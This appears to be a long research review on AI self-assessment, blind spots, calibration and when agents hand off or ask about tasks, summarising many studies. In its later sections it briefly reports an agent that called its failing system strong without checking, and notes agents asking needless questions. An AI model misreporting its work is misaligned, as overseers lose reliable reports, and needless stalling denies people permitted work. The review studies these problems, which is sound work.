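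Weaknesses that come from a lack of checking are a particular problem when handing off tasks. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified results. Tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals can change. If Toner is right, models are likely to be weak at this kind of work, and a system will have few graded results from which to learn that it is weak.

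Uneven abilities can also develop when every answer can be checked and examples are unlimited. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks on an artificial game with known right answers. Each board in the game has four weights distributed among five slots. A board is low if the total in its first slot is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the mode is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance of being high. When it is on, these two chances are swapped. Each network sees the boards one at a time and predicts the chances for the next one.

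The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, with an error less than a thirtieth of the study's limit. But on some specially constructed sequences, they were off by about 0.25 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, which is as large as the error from getting the mode completely wrong.

Tsiokos then used probes to test which totals could be read from a network's activations. A simple probe recovered the first slot's total 97–98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time. The network needed only the first total to make its predictions, and the others became less readable. To a person, adding up slot 1 and adding up slot 2 are the same skill, so someone who had seen the network handle slot 1 almost perfectly would be surprised to see it fail on slot 2.

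Most of the boards that the networks misread had a first-slot total near one of the two cut-offs. Giving the prediction part of the network separately learned totals reduced the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17, but some failures remained even with exact totals. A component that added perfectly also became inexact after a single update of further training on the prediction task.

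Boards near the cut-offs make up only 930 of the 24,435 possible boards, so a shortage of examples may explain part of the pattern. The networks were also tiny, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. The study shows that reliable marking and plentiful data don't always prevent uneven abilities, but it can't show how much of the unevenness in language models arises this way. If much of it does, many weak spots will be hard to predict from a description of the task, because a board with a total of 12 looks much like one with 13.

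### Predicting failure from what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated what each question requires in order to predict whether an AI system would answer it correctly. They wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to "5 or above", for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding what other people believe. Some scales cover other sources of difficulty. For example, ten simple additions need no more mathematical skill than one, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

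A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest used the ratings and a measure of how easily the answer could be guessed. The table gives the averages, with more weight on the more accurate language models.

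| Test questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

For comparison, they fine-tuned a Llama model to predict success directly from the text of each question. It also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It needed 300 hours of training on a graphics processor for each model it predicted, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings were available.

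These AUROCs are higher than most of those in earlier sections for models' own confidence before answering, but the comparison isn't fair because the 20 benchmarks range from very easy to very hard, which makes successes easier to separate from failures. All of the predictors also used only the question, so the results don't show whether adding a model's own confidence would improve the predictions.

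The drop on new benchmarks matters most for finding unknown weak spots. Zhou and colleagues think it happened because their training questions covered too few combinations of demands, and they expect broader coverage to fix it. But the scales may also be incomplete. Two questions with identical ratings always get the same prediction, so the method can't explain why a model answers one and fails the other. The scales describe demands in terms that people understand, and jaggedness is a problem largely because human ideas of difficulty don't fit AI systems well. If the AUROC on new benchmarks stayed near 0.75 even with much broader training data, that would suggest the scales are incomplete. A low average calibration error wouldn't rule this out because, like the average guarantees discussed earlier, it can hide a rare kind of question that the model always gets wrong.

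Predictions were also less robust for the stronger models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested, got 84% right, and models have improved greatly since.

A model's limits are also hard to measure on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Lee reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Testers can't locate a model's limits without tasks it fails, and those become harder to find as models improve.

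### Will the unevenness last?

Toner expects AI to keep getting better while remaining poor at some important things. Besides the difficulty of checking results, she gives three reasons.

- **Context.** A colleague who manages grants at her university has to know which online forms work, which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Very little of this is in a form that she could paste into a prompt.
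- **Adversaries.** A scientist's assistant works among people who want it to succeed, but a military system or a public website faces people who are trying to make it fail.
- **Physical work.** Even jobs that seem purely mental often have a physical side, such as walking through a venue or tinkering with laboratory equipment.

She doesn't claim that any of this is impossible for AI, only that some abilities will arrive much later than others.

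Some of these weaknesses are easier for a system to notice than others. An agent that lacks context may see that a document is missing and ask for it. An attack is harder to notice, because the attacker will try to make it look like an ordinary task.

Toner describes the opposing view, which is that AI will eventually do AI research and use it to fix whatever it is still bad at. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but concede that it may be limited to the present stage of development and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to remove its remaining weaknesses. How long a weakness lasts depends largely on its cause. If a model is bad at something because it has had little practice, automated research could supply the practice quickly. But more research effort won't help with tasks where nobody can tell good work from bad, until someone finds a way to judge the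 results. Some weak spots may therefore disappear very fast while others last for years.

A known weakness can disappear from one version of a model to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of the visual puzzles that Morris and colleagues used in their example, well below the human average of 64.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 75%. But a program can mark these puzzles, and on Toner's account, weaknesses in tasks that a program can mark should disappear soonest. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how long weaknesses in business strategy or grant management will last.

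The same results show how an accurate self-assessment can go out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of these puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro solved 75%, while an average person solves about 64%. Handing every puzzle to an average person would therefore have raised the success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it for Gemini 3 Pro.

A system that always hands off a certain kind of task may never find out that it has improved at it. Gans proves a version of this for users who avoid one region of tasks and learn nothing about it from what they do elsewhere. Improvements in that region don't change their behaviour until they deliberately try it again. He assumes that updates never make a model worse at anything, but fine-tuning on "keep" and "hand off" labels destroyed much of some models' ability in maths. An outdated record of a model's weak spots can therefore lead it to hand off tasks it has since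 learned to do and to keep tasks it can no longer do. Repeating the tests after every update would catch both errors, but only for the kinds of task they include.

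## Can a system find its blind spots by testing itself?

A developer can look for a model's weaknesses by asking the model about them or by testing it on tasks. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tried both with models that answer questions about images. Before a model answered anything, they showed it examples of each kind of question, such as counting objects or reading a chart, and asked what percentage it would get right. When they compared the kinds in pairs, the one that open models gave a lower estimate was the harder one in only 52% of cases, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-6.1 Terra gave its lowest estimate to searching high-resolution images, but it got 94% of those questions right.

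Other models' results were a far better guide. Ranking the kinds of task by the other open models' average accuracy identified the harder of two 94% of the time, because most models do poorly on the same kinds. A developer can therefore use existing models' scores to find many of a new model's weaknesses, but needs another method to find those that only the new model has.

Letting a model try a few questions first made its accuracy somewhat easier to predict. After allowing for other models' accuracy, the advance estimates had a partial correlation of 0.12 with a model's own accuracy, which was not clearly different from zero. Kim and Moon then had each model answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probability it gave to its answers. This raised the partial correlation to 0.26 without anyone having to mark the answers. The correlation is still weak, and because the average measures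 the model's confidence, it will miss the kinds of question on which the model is confident and wrong.

### Errors that nobody checks

Researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns" and errors made with low confidence "known unknowns". Ordinary checking mostly finds known unknowns. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that identifies cats in photographs. A person checks only the photos that the model classifies with low confidence.

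Checking only the tasks a system is unsure about can look efficient because it finds more errors per check, but it misses every error the system makes with high confidence. Suppose a system is 60% confident on 1,000 tasks and gets 400 of them wrong, and is 98% confident on another 9,000 and gets 270 wrong. A reviewer with time for 500 checks would find about 200 errors by checking only low-confidence tasks, but none of the 270 high-confidence errors. Checking only high-confidence tasks would find about 15 of those.

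*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) explains how a classifier can make errors with high confidence. Suppose all the dogs in its training pictures are black and all the cats are white or brown. The classifier can separate them perfectly by colour, so it may never learn to use whiskers or noses. It will then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

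### Paying people to fool the classifier

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) studied a system that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the system correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, it misses roughly one hateful page for every 20,000 pages it checks. A person inspecting random pages would find about 1,000 false alarms for each miss.

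The researchers turned the search into a paid game. Workers looked for pages that the classifier would get wrong, and trusted judges decided whether they had succeeded. A worker earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error, with higher payments when the classifier had been more confident. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labeled hateful, because these were much easier to find. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Splitting the game into two tasks, one for each type of error, made it easy to reject irrelevant submissions.

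For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages players submitted, compared with 9% of the pages in a standard check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These rates overstate the game's advantage, because players saw the classifier's answer before submitting and could discard pages it had labeled correctly. The types of error are more informative than the rates. In a quarter of the errors from the game, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while in most of those from the standard check, it had only narrowly chosen the wrong label.

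The errors also followed patterns, since a new classifier trained on some of the pages from the game did well on the rest. But it did poorly on the errors from the standard check, so the two methods had found different weaknesses.

### Dividing the search among regions

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of which cases to check. Their method starts with cases that a model has confidently given the same label. It also needs an "oracle", meaning any source of right answers. This is usually a person, who can check only a limited number of cases. The method sorts the cases into groups with similar features and confidence. It then repeatedly picks a group, draws a case at random and asks the oracle for the right answer.

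The next group to sample is the one with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 log N / n),

where N is the total number of checks and n is the number in that group. The first part favours groups that have already produced confident errors. The second is a bonus for groups that the search has hardly explored. The full method also charges for each check and gives less weight to old results as a group runs out of cases. Without those adjustments, the scores after 30 checks might look like this:

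| Group | Checks | Errors found | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| B | 18 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

The next check goes to group C, although it has produced no errors, because two checks provide very little evidence about it. If three more checks there also find no errors, the search returns to group A.

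Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on a classifier trained only on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. The search often checked white chihuahuas and brown dogs, but checked white cats, which were in the training pictures, much less. It did better than checking pictures at random or checking those the classifier was least confident about. It also did better than a search for pictures unlike the training data, even though only that search had access to the training data.

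The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features distinguish the clusters. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues say, no method can do better than blind search. Their experiments mostly guaranteed that errors would cluster, because the researchers created the errors by removing whole groups from the training data. Tsiokos's networks show how the second assumption can fail. The networks' errors clustered near the two cut-offs, but only someone who already knew to add up the weights in the first slot would see the cluster.

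People and algorithms can also look for blind spots together. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that learns simple rules to approximate a model's confident predictions, then gives crowd workers each rule to challenge.

### How many random tests are enough?

Suppose a kind of task makes up 1% of the work. One random test misses it with probability 0.99, and n tests all miss it with probability 0.99^n. For this to fall below 5%, n must be at least

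log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1,

so it takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of meeting the kind even once. If the system fails on only half of these tasks, it takes 598 tests to have the same chance of seeing a failure. And if the work consists of 100 kinds that each make up 1%, then 299 tests will leave about five kinds untouched on average. A 95% chance of meeting all of them takes about 760.

A clean record proves less than it seems to. With no failures in n tests, Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound at 95% confidence reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably possible. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so

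p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. In the hate-speech example, where the classifier misses one page in 20,000, an inspector would need to read about 60,000 random pages to have a 95% chance of finding a miss.

Choosing which kinds of task to test can reveal rare failures in far fewer tests than random testing. If a system fails half the time on a kind of task that makes up 0.01% of the work, random testing again needs about 60,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A tester who knows to try that kind needs five. But someone has to think of that kind first, and, as in Gans's bound on mapping reliability, the number of kinds to try can grow very quickly with the number of ways tasks differ.

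### Models that write the tests

Language models can suggest kinds of task far faster than people can. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for a "subject", which could be the same model. In each round, the scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as a short program, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It adjusts the difficulty for the subject and discards the family if it is too similar to existing ones. The subject then attempts the tasks several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered ability, and consistent failure as a weakness.

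With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. When asked to make three simple changes to the sentence about the quick brown fox, it reversed the words and capitalised them but didn't replace "dog" with "cat".

People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgements of the answers (an F1 of 0.86), but less well on tasks that people rated very difficult. When the scoring was wrong, it more often passed a bad answer than failed a good one, which is the worse mistake when looking for blind spots.

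The search was also far from complete. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the proposed tasks were still new. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over as scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it produced 2,873 new tasks, including more unusual ones such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. A model that writes all its own tests won't be tested on tasks it would never propose, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists.

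*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from benchmark questions that a model has already answered. A language model describes the skill that each question needs. A clustering program groups similar skills, then divides each group into smaller ones until it reaches single questions, and a language model names every branch of the resulting tree. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions right on the branch for counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% on the branch for using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

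EvalTree tests whether a model's accuracy on each branch is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a branch only if all its larger sub-branches are weak too, so that it doesn't report all of algebra when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. Narrow weaknesses are hard to confirm this way because they cover few questions. With a threshold of 60% and the usual 5% significance level, a branch with 20 questions counts as weak only if the model gets 7 or fewer right (35%). On a branch with 200 questions, about 54% is low enough. Testing many branches also produces some false alarms, which EvalTree doesn't formally correct for.

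Zeng and colleagues had trouble checking whether their method, EvalTree, finds every weakness, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. So they simulated results for an imaginary model with known weaknesses and tested how well each method recovered them. EvalTree did better than earlier methods, but like them, it can find only weaknesses that the benchmark's questions reveal.

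*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new questions and a tree search to decide what to ask about next. The search divides its effort between unexplored topics and variations on questions that the tested model got wrong, under a rule much like the one that Lakkaraju and colleagues used. The question-writing model can search the web and run code to establish the right answer. The method found ten clusters of failures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 19 for the small Llama 3.1 8B, compared with four for each from existing benchmarks. Each test case cost less than $0.10.

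The 12 models in the study failed 31% to 90% of the questions, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the search is directed towards failures. In the GPT and Mistral families, newer models' failures were concentrated in fewer and narrower topics, such as hyperfine splitting, a detail of atomic physics. This fits Gans's model, in which the remaining gaps become rarer and harder to find as a system improves.

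Other methods divide their tests differently between new and familiar areas. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses a language model to split a field into abilities, then tests those whose results would be most informative about the rest. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) searches for passages similar to ones that have already caused errors. This should find more errors per test, but it may keep the search near known weaknesses. *SkillMentor* (2026) tests agents with a mentor model that explores a working environment, avoids situations it has already covered, and writes tasks meant to expose the agent's weaknesses.

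### Who marks the answers?

Nearly all of these methods need an outside source of correct answers. Attenberg's game relied on judges and Lakkaraju's search on an oracle, just as the agents in Plaut and colleagues' theory relied on a mentor. Without outside help, a system that tests itself has to judge whether its own answers are correct.

A system can test itself by majority vote. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system that improves at maths by diagnosing its own mistakes, using its most common answer to each problem as the reference. Its instructions include a warning that this reference "can occasionally be wrong". If a model answers a problem ten times and gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one twice, the vote will mark the eight wrong answers as correct and the two right ones as mistakes.

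Models may also overrate their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six open models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

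In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people often fail to recognize their limits in the areas where they are least skilled, because judging a piece of work often takes the same skill as doing it well. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will write a sentence that breaks it, reread it and see nothing wrong. Weak performers would therefore overestimate themselves most, a pattern that became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. A model that misunderstands a point of law could likewise write a test on it, answer wrongly and mark its answer correct.

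Critics reply that statistics alone can produce this pattern. Suppose everyone guesses that they will score 60%, whatever their ability. Those who score 40% then overestimate themselves by 20 points, and those who score 80% underestimate themselves by 20. The weakest look the least self-aware, although nobody has any self-knowledge. Luck has a similar effect, known as regression to the mean. Even if everyone knows their long-run average exactly, many of those who score lowest on a particular test will have had bad luck, and they will seem overconfident. Researchers can remove the effect of luck by using one test to sort people into groups and another to measure their overconfidence, but this doesn't remove the effect of everyone making the same guess.

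The terminal agents in *Blind Spots* look a lot like such people, since their predictions varied much less than their actual success rates. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related study by Sun and colleagues, in which models' confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It reports that weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated themselves more than GPT-4o did, and that models were most overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog. Each language had at least 90 questions, so luck probably explains little of this. But a model that had the same confidence in every language would produce the same pattern, and the study does not settle whether the effect is statistical.

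The correlations it offers as further evidence are unconvincing. In the main tables, "overestimation" is the difference between two measures of confidence and does not take accuracy into account. One measure is the confidence a model states. The other comes from asking the model which of two questions it is more confident about, then rescaling the results so that the question ranked lowest gets 0 and the one ranked highest gets 1, however many the model answers correctly. The difference was larger where performance was better, which is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion. The table also gives identical figures for the comparisons across languages and across models. The shared p-value, about 2 in 100 million, is plausible for 37 languages but impossible for six models.

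Other results bear more directly on Kruger and Dunning's argument, which is about the ability to judge work, not just overconfidence. In *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 was better than Qwen3.5-9B both at doing the terminal tasks and at picking out successful attempts. In Xiao and colleagues' study, Qwen was better than Llama both at answering the questions and at judging Llama's answers. These results support the argument, but they don't show that weak models are especially overconfident.

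The link between being able to do a task and being able to check it has exceptions. Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one, and Lu and colleagues rely on this difference when they let a model mark open-ended tasks. Their results were weaker on very difficult tasks, perhaps because checking those tasks is not much easier than doing them, although the people who marked them may also have been wrong.

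### When the world marks the answer

In some tasks, later events show whether the system was right. Attenberg and colleagues call such processes "self-revealing". A bank that misses a fraudulent card payment usually hears about it from the customer, but a firm that classifies a hateful page as harmless may never find out.

Running a program is the fastest way for a model to test its own work. A program that crashes has failed, even if the model that wrote it was certain it would work. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) shows how far a model's judgment can differ from execution. In 630 recorded attacks on agents, the success rate according to a language model judge differed from the rate in real execution by 73 to 100 percentage points. But execution checks only what the test covers. If a model misreads the requirements and writes both the program and its tests, the wrong program may pass. Tests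 written by someone else avoid this problem unless their author shares the misunderstanding.

Huang and colleagues limit their search to questions with verifiable answers, which makes sense because an error in the answer key would look like a weakness in the model. But if Toner is right that models improve fastest where a program can score their work, automated search works best in the fields where training has already removed the most weaknesses.

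Elsewhere, people have to check the answers. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check a memo, checking 299 randomly chosen memos takes about 100 hours. A kind of memo that makes up 1% of the work would appear about three times among them.

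## What do errors of self-assessment cost?

No practical amount of testing will find all of a system's weak spots, so the system will sometimes keep tasks it should hand off. The harm depends on how serious a failure is and whether anyone can repair it. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3 Pro estimated that its finished patches had a 77% chance of working on average, but only 22% worked. If a working patch earned $1 and a faulty one lost $1, the expected gain based on those estimates would be 54 cents per patch, but the actual result would be an average loss of 56 cents.

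### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested how models decide when failure costs money. The model plays a contractor who writes short Python programs. It receives nine offers in a row and estimates its chance of success on each before accepting or declining. An accepted contract pays $1 if the program passes every test and costs $1 if it fails any. The model can see all earlier offers, decisions and results, and is instructed to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

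The offers came from 271 problems that every tested model had solved and 193 that none had. The researchers adjusted the problems slightly for two models released later. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can be ordered in 2^9 = 512 ways, and the researchers used each order once, so half of the contracts at each position were solvable.

Let a be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and b the share of unsolvable ones. The average profit per offer, in dollars, is

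½ × a − ½ × b = (a − b)/2.

A model that perfectly predicted which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Accepting every offer, declining every offer, or deciding by coin toss would earn nothing on average.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4, though larger, did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50%.

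The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's didn't rise at all. Profit can grow without better sorting. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's confidence on solvable and unsolvable contracts follows two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, and that its AUROC is 0.64, the highest that Kaddour and colleagues measured before any work began. If the model accepts 95% of the unsolvable contracts, it also accepts 98% of the solvable ones, and makes less than 2 cents per offer. With a threshold halfway between the centres of the two curves, it accepts 40% of the unsolvable contracts and 60% of the solvable ones, and makes 10 cents per offer. That is the most it can make by moving the threshold, and it would need to sort better to get closer to 50 cents.

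Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed from their stated estimates. A consistent decision-maker accepts a contract when its estimate is above some threshold, and nearly all of the decisions fitted this pattern. The thresholds also show how each model seemed to weigh gains against losses. At a threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

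where w is the profit so far and u(w) is how much the model values having it. A threshold of 50% gives equal weight to gaining and losing a dollar. A threshold of 70% gives the loss 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 times, as much weight. Every model gave losses more weight than gains, so even a modest fall in confidence made it decline many more contracts.

The choices were therefore roughly rational, given estimates that were too high. But a model whose stated chance of success is 70% would also seem to dislike losses if it acted as though the chance were 50%. Its choices alone can't show whether it dislikes losses or is acting on a lower estimate.

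The experiment probably makes self-assessment look easier than it is. It used only problems that either all the models had solved or all had failed, so a model could do well just by identifying which problems are hard for models in general, without assessing its own abilities.

### The price of caution

A stricter threshold also makes a system hand off tasks that it could have done. None of these studies measured this directly, but the two bell curves give an estimate. Their centres are √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. For an AUROC of 0.64, the distance is 0.51. To catch 90% of the tasks that would fail, the threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. That is 0.77 above the centre of the curve for tasks that would succeed, so the system also hands off 78% of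 those.

| AUROC | Successes handed off when catching 90% of failures | Successes handed off when catching 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 78% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 92% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 50% |

Suppose a system would succeed on 50 of 100 tasks. With an AUROC of 0.64 and a threshold that catches 90% of the failures, it keeps only 16 tasks. It completes 11 of these and fails 5, or nearly a third.

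Whether this is worthwhile depends on the loss from each handoff. Suppose the helper always succeeds and each failure counts as a loss of 1. The system would then do better than with this threshold by handing off all 100 tasks if each handoff counts as a loss of less than about 0.31, or by keeping them all if it counts as more than about 0.54.

Blind spots make the problem worse than the bell curves suggest, because a stricter confidence threshold doesn't catch failures in which the system is as confident as it is in any success.

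### A project with ten steps

Suppose a project includes ten steps beyond the system's ability and fails if the system attempts any of them itself. If the system recognises each one with a probability of 0.9, it catches all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). With a probability of 0.99, it catches all ten 90% of the time. But by the estimate above, to reach 0.99, a system with an AUROC of 0.64 would have to hand off 97% of the steps it could do itself.

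Repairing missed steps can help a great deal. If the system recognises each step with a probability of 0.9 and someone notices and repairs 80% of the steps it misses, the chance of an unrepaired miss falls to 0.02 per step, and the ten-step project succeeds 82% of the time (0.98^10).

These figures assume that each miss and each repair is independent of the others. Blind spots violate this assumption, because a system that misses one step tends to miss others of the same kind. In each row of this table, the system recognises 90% of the difficult steps on average.

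| Pattern of misses | Success without repair | Success with 80% of misses repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Each step independent | 35% | 82% |
| Ten steps of one kind, all recognised in 90% of projects and all missed in the rest | 90% | 91% |
| Ten kinds of step, one of which the system never recognises | 0% | 80% |

When all ten misses occur together, most projects go well, but repair hardly helps because someone has to find all ten. In the last row, which describes an unevenly capable system, every project fails without repair, and trying again doesn't help. The 80% in that row assumes that the person or model making repairs doesn't share the system's blind spot, which a system checking its own work would.

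*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation by removing or obscuring three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person questions, and had to resolve every gap to complete the task. They lacked information rather than ability, but they too had to notice that they needed help. The table shows the database results, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

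| | Tasks solved with full information | Gaps resolved by asking | Tasks solved when asking was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 59.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 61.2% | 39.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

GPT-5.4's misses were probably not independent. If it had resolved each gap independently with a probability of 0.227, it would have solved about 3.5% of the tasks in three attempts, even with only three gaps per task. It actually solved 17.3%. Lucky guesses might explain some of the difference, but Trinh and colleagues limited these by excluding tasks that their reference models passed more than 5% of the time without asking. More likely, GPT-5.4 asked about everything it needed on some tasks and about little or nothing on most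 of the others.

### What can replace self-knowledge?

Handing off more tasks can help a system that can't tell which ones are beyond it, if help is easy to get and the difficulty is visible at the start. But many difficulties appear only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about the database tasks without opening the databases, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore them. Asking about everything also takes time. In their example, using an agent that needs 50 questions to find four of a task's five gaps takes longer than doing the work by hand.

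Another substitute is to try tasks and learn from failure. The contract experiment made this easy, because each failure cost a dollar and the model saw a reliable result at once. Feedback on open-ended work is less clear. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, describes an agent that tried to improve how another program learns from stored experience. Without first running basic checks, the agent called its system strong, though the system's average score was about 17 and the existing method's was 3,395. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training, and went on tuning a method that didn't work.

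Learning from failure is worst suited to mistakes that nobody can undo. As Plaut and colleagues put it, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Even a risk that keeps shrinking can add up to near-certain disaster. Suppose that a learner's chance of disaster is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. By step 99 the chance is down to 1%, which looks like excellent progress. But the chance of getting through all 99 steps is

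1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 = 1/100.

An outside record of results avoids relying on the system's own judgement. Fang and colleagues, cited by Barkan and colleagues, added a summary of past successes and failures to the prompt to improve calibration. But in the contract experiment, a model could have learned from an overall success rate only that half of the contracts were beyond it, not which ones. A record for each kind of task is more useful, as long as the same kinds recur and the model hasn't changed. There may be no record for a new, irreversible step.

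Recognising that an action can't be undone may be easier than predicting whether it will go wrong, so a system could follow a fixed rule to ask before every irreversible action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten recent models consider reversibility when deciding whether to act or check with the user. One pair of scenarios contrasted moving a file to the trash, where it would stay recoverable for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. Across 12 such pairs, models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Some pairs also differed in other ways, so the effect of irreversibility alone is less certain. Given explicit written rules, three of the models made the right decision 97% to 100% of the time, averaged over the types of decision.

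But all ten models stopped to ask less often when they had tools than when they judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. With tools, the model had to think of the action itself, which may explain part of the drop. The gap is a reason to build the rule into the harness, which can block an irreversible action until a person approves it, whatever the model decides. The harness would still need a reliable list of such actions, and the person approving them would have to know enough to spot a mistake.

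### How often do agents stop to ask?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

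Claude's reasons for stopping suggest that it rarely doubts its own ability. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%), or get approval (11%). These five reasons cover 92% of the stops, and none of them is that the task was too hard. An agent that notices missing access may still fail to notice that it lacks the skill for a task. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and the list isn't complete.

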